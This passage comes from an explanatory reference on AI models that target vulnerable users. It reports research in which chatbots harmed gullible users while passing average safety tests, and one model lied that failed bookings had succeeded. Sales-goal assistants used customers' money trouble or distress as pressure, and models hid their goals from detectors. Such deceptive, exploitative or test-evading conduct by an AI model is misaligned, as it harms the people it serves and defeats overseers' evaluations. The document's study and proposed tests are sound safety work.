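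Another follow-up removed the notes and gave both groups identical opening messages, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation who was gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Since the groups were the same size, about 79% of the people it harmed were gameable. If only 2% of users were gameable and the rates stayed the same, that share would be about 7%. The rates would probably change too, because the chatbot would lose more from each wrong guess than it gained from the few right ones.

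### Why average scores missed it

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The models trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model.

An average can hide targeting when the targeted users are rare. If a model gives harmful replies to 90% of gameable users and to nobody else, and gameable users are 2% of the total, only 1.8% of its replies are harmful. The tests also lacked the cues that trigger the behaviour. They used tasks such as answering quiz questions, commenting on poems and completing sentences, and none involved a gullible user asking for advice.

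Attempts to fix the problem could make it harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful replies. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in a simulated booking service, where the model trained on unfiltered data had learned to lie about failed bookings by saying they had succeeded, the model trained on filtered data learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

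*Safe for Whom?* (2025) tested models' advice and found it consistently less safe for highly vulnerable users. Scores averaged over all users hid the gap.

### Do real users reward harmful replies?

Williams and colleagues designed some simulated users to reward harmful replies, and in most versions they included a cue identifying those users. Their results show that training can produce targeting under those conditions, but not how often the conditions occur. They argue that targeting could emerge even if only a small minority of real users gave such feedback.

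Developers do train on users' approval. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models, and that it gave short-term feedback too much weight in one update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after that update was released on 25 April 2025, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The episode shows that the pressure to please users exists outside simulations, but it does not show that the model behaved worse with vulnerable people than with others.

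In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. They also looked for conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. These conversations were more common the more vulnerable the user was. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, they got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

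Real users therefore sometimes reward replies that may harm them. But Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude treated vulnerable people differently or whether vulnerable people asked for different things. Many of the users in these conversations were seeking validation, and Claude might have given it to anyone who asked in the same way. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) ran 900 sessions in which a distressed user asked a commercial model to recommend a luxury product. In some replies, the model sympathised with the user, gently discouraged the purchase and then gave detailed help with it, but it might have given the same help to a user who wasn't distressed. To separate the effect of vulnerability from the effect of the request, researchers need messages that are identical except for the signs of vulnerability.

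### Changing one sentence

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 15 models in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They studied customer-service assistants, which often run on a language model with company instructions that customers can't see. These instructions can include a sales goal.

The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions, 45 in each of 12 areas such as health, insurance and travel. Each decision had two options, such as a $420 refund or a $150 voucher for an airline customer.

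The researchers first asked each model 20 times which option it would recommend if it had no sales goal. They kept a decision for that model only if at least 12 answers were clear and at least 80% of the clear answers agreed, which left 96% of the model-decision pairs. The option the model did not recommend then became the company's sales goal. For example, one model recommended the refund all 20 times, so its goal was to get customers to take the voucher. If it then started recommending the voucher, the sales goal was the likely reason.

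Every customer message came in two versions that differed by a single sentence about the customer's circumstances. For example, the customer said that money was extremely tight in one version and that it was not an issue in the other. The other three pairs of sentences concerned anxiety, knowledge of the subject and having someone to talk to.

Each model wrote two replies to every message under each of five sets of instructions. The first set contained no goal, and the second only stated one. The other three each stated the goal and added an order to hide it and sound neutral, a claim that it was approved company policy, or a score of 100 points for each success. This made 80 replies for each combination of model and decision, or 619,600 altogether.

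Two more language models then judged whether each reply pushed the customer toward the goal and whether it exploited the disclosure. A reply counted as exploiting the disclosure if it used the customer's circumstance as a reason or as pressure to accept the goal option, decide immediately or stop asking other people. Sympathy alone did not count. The judges agreed less often about exploitation than about pushing, but when they agreed, their labels closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of replies.

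The measure of targeting is a difference-in-differences:

τ = (e_goal,vulnerable − e_none,vulnerable) − (e_goal,control − e_none,control).

Here e is the share of replies that exploit the disclosure. The first part of each subscript shows whether the model had a goal, and the second shows which version of the message it received. The rates below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Customer's message | Exploitation with no goal | Exploitation with a goal | Increase |
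|---|---|---|---|
| Money is extremely tight | 5% | 29% | 24 points |
| Money is not an issue | 3% | 15% | 12 points |

The targeting effect is 24 − 12 = 12 percentage points. Subtracting the rates with no goal removes what the model would have said anyway. Subtracting the control group's increase removes the effect of the model's general tendency to use whatever a customer mentions. That tendency can affect well-off customers too, because an assistant can tell them they can easily afford the upgrade.

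### Who used what customers disclosed

Fourteen of the 15 models followed the company's goal. The nine open models, which anyone can download, pushed the goal option in 54% of replies when they had a stated goal and 14% when they had none. Offering points for success raised the rate from 54% to 69%. Google's three Gemini models pushed a stated goal in 86% to 91% of replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, pushing the goal option in no more than 2.1% of replies under any instructions.

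Twelve models used disclosures of distress or money trouble to support the goal. The table gives the average targeting effects for a stated goal, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| What the customer discloses | Matched control | Nine open models | Six commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too anxious to think straight | Calm, with time to decide | 6.7 (5.2 to 8.2) | 8.7 (6.5 to 10.9) |
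| Very short of money | Money is not an issue | 10.4 (8.3 to 12.4) | 9.0 (6.4 to 11.7) |
| Doesn't understand the subject | Knows the subject fairly well | −3.4 (−4.5 to −2.3) | −6.8 (−8.1 to −5.4) |
| Has nobody to talk to | Has family and friends to ask | 0.0 (−1.0 to 1.0) | −0.6 (−2.1 to 0.9) |

The negative effects for lack of knowledge mean that a goal increased exploitation more when customers said they knew the subject. This may be because a model can flatter a confident customer into skipping a precaution.

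The models used different weaknesses depending on what they were promoting. In the open models, distress had an effect of 14.5 points when the goal was a costlier or faster option, but only 1.7 points when the goal was to skip some protection. The effects of money trouble were 5.7 and 12.7 points, respectively. One Gemini reply to a waiter who was short of money described the last six days of his antibiotics as mostly an expensive precaution.

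Some of these arguments may be partly fair, since a person with little money has a reason to prefer the cheaper option. But the customer was equally poor when the model had no goal, so a positive effect means having something to sell made the model use the customer's poverty as an argument more often.

When the open models had to hide the goal and sound neutral, they pushed it in only 26% of replies. The effect of distress almost disappeared, but the effect of money trouble stayed at about 10 points.

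Newer models were not consistently better or worse than older ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Gemini model in the study, had effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money trouble. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini pushed the goal in 31% of replies, but its effect for money trouble was −6.7 points. It advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. The results for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol show that a capable model given a company's goal does not necessarily exploit a customer's weakness.

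Because the customers in this study volunteer their weaknesses, the study measures how models use a known vulnerability, not whether they can discover a hidden one. The models also have to answer every customer, so they cannot choose whom to approach. A model could push a voucher equally hard on everyone and still have a high targeting effect by changing its arguments for poorer customers, which is closer to tailoring than to target selection.

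Jiang and colleagues also recorded only what the models wrote. No real customer read the replies, so the study can't show whether mentioning someone's money trouble would have made them more likely to take the voucher. Akbulut and colleagues found a mismatch between manipulative tactics and their effects, which is a reason not to assume that it would.

### Can an outsider spot such replies?

A regulator or website host may see a conversation without seeing the company's instructions. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the conversation alone is enough to distinguish replies that exploit a disclosure from ordinary sales talk. They trained small text classifiers on replies from the open models and tested them on new decisions, including replies from commercial models. Half of the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

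The best classifier was right 79% of the time when it read only the reply, and 83% when it also read the customer's message. General-purpose language models without special training were right at most 62% of the time. The classifiers missed more exploitative replies to vulnerable customers than to the matched controls, possibly because comforting someone about money and using their money trouble against them take many of the same words.

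In a more realistic mixture, where about 9% of replies were exploitative pushes, classifiers that read both messages caught roughly two-thirds of these pushes. About a third of the replies they flagged were false alarms. When the training data left out the type of vulnerability in the test, the chance that a classifier ranked a random exploitative push above a random ordinary one dropped from 84% to 73%.

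It was harder to tell whether the company had set a goal at all, since models sometimes push an option on their own. When commercial models had a stated goal, a classifier could distinguish these cases from those without a company goal in 94% of random pairs. When the model was told to hide the goal, this fell to 53%, barely better than guessing. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised it to 84%.

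### Circumstances that models infer

Assistants with access to someone's email may not need the person to disclose anything. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as personal assistants that recommended flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. They invented 32 users with different finances, jobs, health, life events and neighbourhoods, who all made the same requests. The assistants could look at a user's profile or inbox, but had no business goal or instruction to consider wealth.

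Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. On average, the flights recommended to wealthier users cost $85 more than those recommended by an assistant with no personal information, and the flights recommended to poorer users cost $51 less. Much of the gap remained when the assistants had to infer wealth from emails alone. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it chose the two about money in 97% of trials.

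Wealth is not a vulnerability, and a richer traveller may well prefer a better seat. But some models kept recommending more expensive options to wealthier users even when they had explicitly asked for the cheapest. The study shows that models can infer a characteristic nobody mentioned and act on it without instructions. It doesn't show that they can find susceptible people, because the emails contained fairly plain signs of wealth and nobody measured whether users would accept the recommendations.

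Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether models promote sponsored flights more to users who seem wealthy or to those who seem poor. They encouraged 23 models to favour airlines that paid the company a commission, then had users ask for a flight. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative. The models recommended it 64% of the time to users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49% of the time to disadvantaged users. In a second test, where the user had already chosen another airline, some open models brought up the sponsored flight more often with disadvantaged users. Llama 4 Maverick did so with 53% of disadvantaged users and 31% of privileged ones when it reasoned step by step.

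The two studies measured different things, which may explain why the first result seems to conflict with the finding that models exploit money trouble. Wu and colleagues counted how often models recommended an expensive product, while Jiang and colleagues counted how often models used a customer's circumstances as an argument. The open models in the later study used money trouble mostly to sell options that skipped a protection, which can look like a saving. Both results would make sense if models tend to offer people whatever seems plausible for someone in their position. Poorer customers would then see fewer costly upgrades but more encouragement to skip a precaution.

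Models might also recommend expensive credit more often to people in financial trouble. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, people in serious financial trouble asked for advice from models instructed to promote payday lenders when this would benefit the user. Nine of the ten models recommended the loans in over 60% of replies, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. The test had no comparison group of people with secure finances, so it shows that most of the models would recommend a harmful product to vulnerable people, but not that they would do so more often than to other people.

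## Should target selection be evaluated in its own right?

AI developers and regulators already treat manipulation as a risk worth assessing. Their tests usually give a model someone to persuade and measure the effect. Such tests can't measure how well the model chooses whom to target, because the researchers make that choice.

### What current tests measure

In one of the largest tests, Akbulut and colleagues studied Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion, from 0 to 100, on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others had a conversation of at least five turns with the model, which had a hidden goal. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency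 in one version, and to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone in the other. Participants then gave their opinion again and had chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

Telling the model to manipulate raised the share of its replies that contained a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. On public policy, the model changed opinions more than the cards did whether or not it was told to manipulate, and the two versions did not differ significantly. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so this is the main evidence that how often a model manipulates is a poor guide to how well it does so. The instructions made some difference on other topics, where the model told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing views on investments and at reversing their views on supplements.

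Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, while maligning other groups was associated with larger ones. The model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, so these correlations don't show that guilt backfires.

The study provides little evidence about who is susceptible. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons of outcomes, and on health and public policy they were more likely to commit to an action. But these comparisons did not subtract the control group's results, so Indian participants may have been more willing to sign a petition regardless of what they had read or discussed. Akbulut and colleagues leave research on the exploitation of vulnerable groups to future work.

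Other tests replace the human participants with language models. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine such tests on the same 15 models. In one, the model being tested plays a con artist who tries to talk a simulated person into donating money. None of the nine lets the model choose whom to persuade.

The tests also ranked the models' persuasiveness differently. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order. Refusals lowered the agreement by about a quarter, because some models declined the manipulative tasks and scored zero on them. If two persuasion tests correlate this weakly, a persuasion score is unlikely to be a good substitute for a test of target selection.

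Anthropic has tested whether its Mythos Preview model can run influence campaigns, which is closer to what a fraudster or propagandist would want. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the results, the model was more capable than its predecessors but still depended on people for most steps. It was poor at managing fake personas and at social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) on a large scale. Running a campaign may involve choosing targets, but a score for the whole campaign would not show how well the model chose them.

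### What safety frameworks and EU rules cover

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI; 2025) comes closest to mentioning target selection. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. One is harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting".

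The Code's glossary defines deception but not personalised targeting. The phrase could mean choosing people, tailoring messages to them, or both, so a company could reasonably think that testing tailored messages is enough. The definition also concerns attempts to influence large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it fits an election campaign better than a fraud against a few thousand carefully chosen pensioners.

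Companies' own frameworks say less about targeting:

- **Google.** Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an exploratory danger level for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model", with severe harm as a likely result. The framework doesn't mention choosing targets. A model that gave a human fraudster an excellent list of names would not meet this description, because the victims would never talk to it.
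- **OpenAI.** In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks. It said it would rely instead on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics highlighted the removal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with newer laws, does cover harmful manipulation but calls its approach exploratory. Its definition mentions influence operations and election interference, and leaves out the Code's phrase about personalised targeting.
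- **Anthropic.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for manipulation. Anthropic has covered manipulation since December 2025 in a separate compliance framework, which sorts models into tiers by capability.

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

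A system that found people with dementia and sold them worthless investments would probably break this rule. A customer-service assistant that used someone's money trouble to push a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund probably would not, because a court might not consider the loss significant. The rule doesn't list loneliness, gullibility or past losses to fraud, though a court might count them as part of someone's social situation. Article 5 prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities but not the ability to detect them, so it doesn't require anyone to test for that ability.

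### The case for a separate test

The arguments and proposals from here on are this reference's own, except those credited to a source.

Two equally persuasive models can do very different amounts of harm if one is better at choosing targets. Suppose each model has a list of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom would send money to a fake charity if contacted, but has time to contact only 5,000. The first model chooses at random and finds about 50 victims. The second ranks people by how susceptible they seem, contacts the top 5,000, and finds 300. A persuasion test on randomly chosen participants would give both models the same score, although the second defrauds six times as many people.

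Persuasion studies should report how much effects vary as well as the average, particularly since a chatbot can pass standard tests after learning to mislead just 2% of its users. This variation can show that some people are highly susceptible, but it doesn't show whether a model can find them.

Target selection also works with any message, including one that a person wrote. Epsilon and Macromark helped fraudsters by supplying names. Safeguards on what a model writes don't prevent this kind of help. A model that refuses to write a fraudulent letter may still sort a customer list for a fraudster, because charities and shops make the same request for honest reasons.

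The best reply is that fraudsters could buy lists of susceptible people long before language models existed, so the important question is how much a model adds to the tools they already have. This is a good reason to compare models with those tools, but it doesn't show that models add little.

AI agents could add a lot to target selection because of the data they can read. A list broker might know that a woman once paid for an astrology reading. An assistant with access to her inbox might also know that her husband has just died and that she is waiting for an insurance payment. An agent with a sales quota and an address book could read about, rank and contact thousands of people without anyone reviewing its choices. Priyanshu and colleagues have already found that some assistants looked for signs of wealth in users' emails and recommended more expensive products to richer users.

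Developers could limit what agents can read, regardless of how well they choose targets. But people give assistants access to their email because it is useful, and every restriction makes the assistants less useful. Developers could better decide which restrictions are worthwhile if they knew how much each kind of data improves a model's choice of targets.

### The case against

The measured gains from targeting are mostly small. Choosing people by a personality trait inferred from their data might make a political message about 10% more effective, and messages tailored by language models have often done no better than generic ones. A company with limited time for safety testing could reasonably test for risks from biological weapons or cyberattacks first.

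These small gains come mainly from experiments on tailoring, or from calculations about a single personality trait. They provide little evidence about a model that reads someone's messages for direct signs of susceptibility. A weak ranking can also matter more when harm falls on a few people. In the earlier example of one person in 100 who would hand over their savings, a correlation of only 0.06 made targeting two and a half times as harmful.

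Choosing targets well may remain valuable even when messages are free, because it helps fraudsters avoid attention. This responds to another objection, that fraudsters have less need to choose when AI makes it cheap to contact everyone, as Herley's model implies. Suppose a platform closes a fraudster's account after 20 complaints, and one in 500 people who don't fall for the scam complains. He can then contact roughly 10,000 people before losing the account. If 1% of them pay, he finds about 100 victims. If better selection raises the share to 3%, he finds about 300.

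Simple statistical models may also choose targets as well as a language model. In the student-aid trial, a basic model that predicted who would file without reminders ranked students better than a causal forest did. If a model simple enough to run in a spreadsheet works as well, withholding a language model protects nobody. But a simple model needs data on past behavior, which a new fraudster may not have. A language model can rank people from their messages without training examples, so it could help inexperienced criminals even if it is no better than the methods large companies already use.

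The most serious objection is that a good test could become a guide to finding victims. To score a model's choices, researchers must know which kinds of people responded. Publishing that data would help criminals directly, and a developer could use the score as a training target. Researchers could reduce the danger by testing harmless messages, keeping the data private and publishing only summary results. But outsiders would then find the results harder to check, and skill at choosing people for a harmless message might not carry over to fraud.

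OpenAI has published an argument against testing manipulation before release, saying that many of the risks, such as influence operations, are best handled through measures like monitoring after release. Monitoring can catch a campaign that posts thousands of similar messages. It is less suited to detecting target selection, because a request to rank customers may look like ordinary marketing and any fraud may happen later by telephone. A developer also can't monitor copies of an open model that people run on their own computers.

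Two of these objections, that the gains are small and that simple models do as well, can be tested. They justify starting with a small, cheap test, but not assuming its result. The objection that a test could help criminals is different, because a better test would help them more. On balance, target selection should be measured separately, but it doesn't necessarily need its own risk category. Companies that already assess manipulation could add the result to those assessments.

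### The same skill can protect people

A bank that wants to warn customers about scams needs to know who would pay a fraudster, and the fraudster wants to know the same thing. A payment that is the effect of the fraudster's message is part of the baseline risk for the bank, because it is what would happen without a warning.

The bank also has to predict which customers would act differently if warned. In an example with invented figures, its staff can call 100 customers and must choose between two groups.

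| Group of 100 customers | Lose money without a warning | Lose money after a warning | Victims prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| Moderate risk | 20% | 5% | 15 |

Calling the customers at highest risk would prevent only two losses, perhaps because many of them trust the fraudster more than the bank. Calling the other group would prevent 15. The bank could try something stronger for the first group, such as delaying large payments.

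Chatbots need a related skill when they talk to people in distress, because someone who mentions debt, panic or thoughts of self-harm may need a different answer from someone who asks the same question out of curiosity. OpenAI published a post in May 2026 about helping ChatGPT recognise context in sensitive conversations, according to ConductAtlas's copy of OpenAI's safety page.

Training models to ignore signs of vulnerability would therefore be a poor safeguard, because it would stop them from using those signs to protect people as well as to exploit them. In Jiang and colleagues' study of customer service, several models used a customer's mention of money trouble to sell something, while GPT-5.4-mini used the same mention as a reason to advise against a purchase.

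### What should follow from a high score?

A high score should lead to limits on how people can use the skill, rather than automatically withholding the model. The right response depends on what the model adds to existing tools and on whether it selects susceptible people without being asked.

| Result | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The model chooses no better than a simple method that criminals could already use | Add no new restrictions, and test later models |
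| It chooses much better, but only when asked | Refuse requests to rank people by gullibility, and check who is ranking large numbers of people |
| It seeks out susceptible people on its own to meet a goal | Retrain it, and until that works, don't let sales agents choose whom to contact |
| It scores low because it refuses the task | Test a version that doesn't refuse |

The last row matters because a score can reflect both a model's ability and its willingness, as Dementaviciute and colleagues found for persuasion. In Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, the fully trained version of Mythos Preview refused from the start and completed almost none of the tasks. Refusals are a safeguard when a company controls access to its model, but a much weaker one when anyone can download the model, because users can often train the refusals away.

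If a model reaches Google's manipulation level, the company must already develop safeguards, test how easily people can get around them and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its reviewers must approve the case before the model's release. Google recommends only moderate security against theft of the model, partly because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly enough for society to respond. That may be true of political persuasion, but a scammer can take a pensioner's savings within hours.

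The same process could cover target selection if Google broadened its definition to include helping someone else choose victims. Reviewers would also have to weigh the protective uses. A bank can prove its identity, sign a contract and let auditors inspect how it uses a ranking, whereas most fraudsters can't. A developer could allow verified banks to rank their own customers by their risk of being defrauded, while refusing the same request from an anonymous account. Verification alone would not be enough, since Epsilon was a large, well-known company when its employees sold lists to fraudsters. The developer would also need to check what happens to the names.

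## How could an evaluation of target selection be built?

No published study appears to have asked a general-purpose language model to rank people by susceptibility to persuasion before contact, and then checked the ranking against a randomised trial. The design proposed below combines existing methods to do this. Researchers would take a finished trial, show the model what they knew about each participant beforehand, and ask it to rank participants by how much the message would change them. They would then compare the ranking with the trial's results.

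### The closest existing tests

The nearest example comes from online shopping. Midavaine, Fok and colleagues (2026), in *LCM-Promo*, trained a small language model to choose discounts for lapsed customers of the delivery company iFood. They used a randomised trial of a single discount to compare its rankings with those of a standard uplift model trained on earlier trials. The two models had similar Qini coefficients, but the standard model was better at picking the 30% of customers who responded most. In a month-long live test, the language model raised the share of customers who ordered by a relative 1% and cut the cost of promotions by 6%, compared with iFood's previous method.

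The model was trained on iFood's own sales records, so these results don't show what an ordinary chatbot could do. The training also treated the discount at which a customer ordered as the smallest one that would have worked, so a customer who would have paid full price could look like one persuaded by the discount.

Two other papers come close to evaluating target selection with general-purpose models. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) tests whether a model can tell if someone with certain demographics would find an argument convincing, which is different from whether the argument would change that person's mind. In *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026), GPT-5.4 read profiles of about 127,000 characters each and predicted what every participant in two 600-person experiments would choose under both opt-in and opt-out conditions. The choices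 were about organ donation and green energy. Subtracting one prediction from the other would give an estimated effect for each person, which could be used to rank the participants. But the paper used the predictions to study average effects, and the model's estimates of those were substantially biased.

Other evidence suggests that average effects are easier to predict than differences between people. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, though they were too large. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Cui and coauthors in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A letter working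 better on pensioners than on students would be an interaction, but many interactions in psychology experiments don't involve differences between people.

### Choosing the trial

The message should be harmless or useful, such as a reminder to apply for student aid or book a vaccination. Everyone in the treatment group should get the same message, so that the test measures selection alone.

People must also differ in how they respond, or even a perfect selector will score zero. In Aldahoul and colleagues' persuasion experiment, for example, the effect did not depend on how much people trusted language models or how familiar they were with them. Before testing a language model, researchers could therefore train a statistical model on half of a trial and check whether it can rank people in the other half by how much they respond. If it can't, a low score for the language model on that trial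 would be weak evidence of poor ability.

The profiles need to date from before the trial began. *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation* (Feng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong in online pricing. If a shop adds the word "clearance" to a product's title after deciding to discount it, the title reveals that the product was discounted, and a model can learn to rely on that clue. In a charity's trial, a note that someone "asked us to stop writing" would reveal both that she got the letter and how she responded. Randomisation doesn't solve this, because it balances what was true of people before the letters went out, not what staff wrote afterwards. The simplest safeguard is to copy every profile before anyone assigns the letters.

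The model's training data must not include the results either. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4's predictions of people's wages and habits on survey data released in October 2024, using a version whose training data ended in April 2023. An unpublished trial is safer still, because training on even a summary of the findings could teach the model that older people responded most. The model also needs to run without internet access, so that it can't look the results up.

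### Getting a ranking from the model

The model would read the message and one profile at a time, then estimate how much the message would change what that person does. Gao and colleagues sketch, but don't test, a similar prompt that describes a 37-year-old man from Tennessee and asks how getting public health insurance would affect how often he visits a doctor. Researchers could instead ask for two predictions, with and without the insurance, and subtract one from the other. The difference can be inaccurate even when both predictions are fairly accurate, so researchers should try both approaches on a separate practice trial.

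They should then keep the approach that ranks people best in the practice trial, even if another imitates people more realistically, because realism predicted treatment effects poorly in Li and Ji's study. The practice trial therefore has to include both people who got the message and people who didn't.

Some models may give almost everyone the same score. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) tested a model on 133 questions from an American political survey. For 40 of them, its predictions contained no useful information about individuals. Its predictions of how respondents had voted in 2024, and of what they thought the United States should do about the war in Gaza, were nearly identical for everyone. Yadlowsky and colleagues deal with ties by averaging over every possible order of the tied people, so a model that gave everyone the same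 score would do no better than chance. Asking for scores from 0 to 1,000, or averaging several runs, would break some ties.

It would also be worth running the test again after giving the model some other participants' results. The model would then be in a position like that of a fraudster who knows who has paid before, rather than that of a new fraudster. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) argues that predictions made without such results should usually be weaker, because the model has no information about how people in that study behave. Zhu and colleagues used human results from a quarter of their sample to correct GPT-4o's estimates of average effects, which cut the typical error from 0.224 to 0.112. Correcting its estimates of differences between people took more human data.

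Once the model has submitted its final ranking, the researchers can look at the outcomes. They would estimate the message's effect separately for the top fifth of the ranking and for everyone else, and score the whole ranking using AUTOC and the Qini coefficient.

### What the model has to beat

If the model's ranking beats chance, it can partly predict who responds, but ranking people by age might do just as well. Researchers can score several simpler rankings for comparison without running another trial.

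| Rival ranking | How it orders people | What it would mean if the model did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | At random | The model has some ability to select targets |
| Age alone | Oldest or youngest first, decided in advance | It does more than apply a stereotype about age |
| Starting attitude | Undecided people first, for example | It adds something to one survey question |
| Statistical model | By effects estimated from other people's results | It adds something to what an organisation with its own data can do |
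| Human experts | By the judgement of fundraisers or fraud investigators | It adds something to professional skill |

Starting attitude is a fairer benchmark here than in studies that only measure how far people's ratings moved. In a randomised trial, regression to the mean affects both groups, so it cancels out when researchers compare them.

The statistical model can be simple. Across the real and artificial datasets that Panagopoulos compared, simple methods built on good prediction models were consistently competitive with specialised ones. Evaluators could train the statistical model on 100 people, then 200, then 400 and so on, to find how many it needs to match the language model, as Gao and colleagues do when scoring predictions. A regulator may find that number easier to interpret than an AUTOC score, because it shows how much data a criminal could avoid collecting by using the language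 model.

Fifty experts could each rate 200 profiles to cover a set of 10,000, which is too many for one expert to rank. They could also agree on a rule, such as putting recently widowed people first, and use a computer to apply it to every profile.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose the outcome is an opinion on a 100-point scale, and that it varies between people with a standard deviation of 22 points. That is roughly how much the changes in people's ratings varied in Shen and colleagues' experiment with AI advice. Half of the participants get the message. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a message effect that is 3 points larger in the top fifth than in the rest, using the usual 5% significance threshold. The number of people they need is

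N = 4σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (q(1 − q)d²),

where σ is the standard deviation, q is the share of people in the top group and d is the difference between the two effects. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. This gives

N = 4 × 22² × 2.8² ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 × 3²) ≈ 10,500.

The total has to be so large because only about 1,050 of these people would be in the top fifth and also get the message. The table gives the totals for other cases.

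| Difference between the two effects | Top tenth against the rest | Top fifth against the rest | Top half against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 169,000 | 95,000 | 61,000 |
| 2 points | 42,000 | 24,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 points | 18,700 | 10,500 | 6,700 |
| 5 points | 6,700 | 3,800 | 2,400 |

A ranking would have to be very good to produce a 3-point difference. If individual effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the ranking would need a correlation of about 0.57 with people's true susceptibility. The correlation of 0.06 in the earlier example of an inferred personality trait would produce a difference of only 0.3 points, which would take nearly a million people to detect. A test on 10,500 people that found no difference would therefore rule out a very good selector but not a weak one, and a weak one can still do serious harm when a few people are extremely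 susceptible.

Showing that the model selects better than another ranking can take even more people. Suppose half of the people in the model's top fifth are also in the age ranking's top fifth, and the model's top fifth responds by 2 points more. Only the people who aren't in both groups can contribute to that difference, so detecting it would take about 19,000 participants.

Researchers could reduce the number of participants they need by including each person's starting opinion in a regression, rather than just subtracting it from the final opinion. If opinions before and after the trial vary equally and have a correlation of 0.7, the reduction is about 15%.

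Fake phishing emails, which some employers send to staff as training, would reduce the required sample much more. Almost no one would click without being sent the email, so the test needs no control group. If 10% of the fifth that the model ranks as most susceptible click, compared with 3.75% of everyone else, about 1,000 people are enough. This test is also closer than a trial of reminders to the harm that evaluators care about, which would make its results more useful to criminals.

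### Separating selection from tailoring

To learn whether a model is better at choosing people or at tailoring the message to them, researchers need a new trial that compares random people with people the model chose, and a generic message with one the model tailored to each recipient. A finished trial of one message can't show this. The effects below are invented, and each is the difference from sending no message.

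| | Generic message | Tailored message |
|---|---|---|
| Random people | 3 points | 4 points |
| People the model chose | 5 points | 7 points |

Selection alone adds 2 points and tailoring alone adds 1. Doing both adds 4, which is 1 more than the sum of the separate gains. Tailoring adds 2 points among the chosen people but only 1 among people in general, perhaps because the model chose people whose profiles contained more information it could use. An experiment that compared only the top left and bottom right cells of the table would find the 4-point gain but not how much of it came from selection, tailoring, or the combination of the two.

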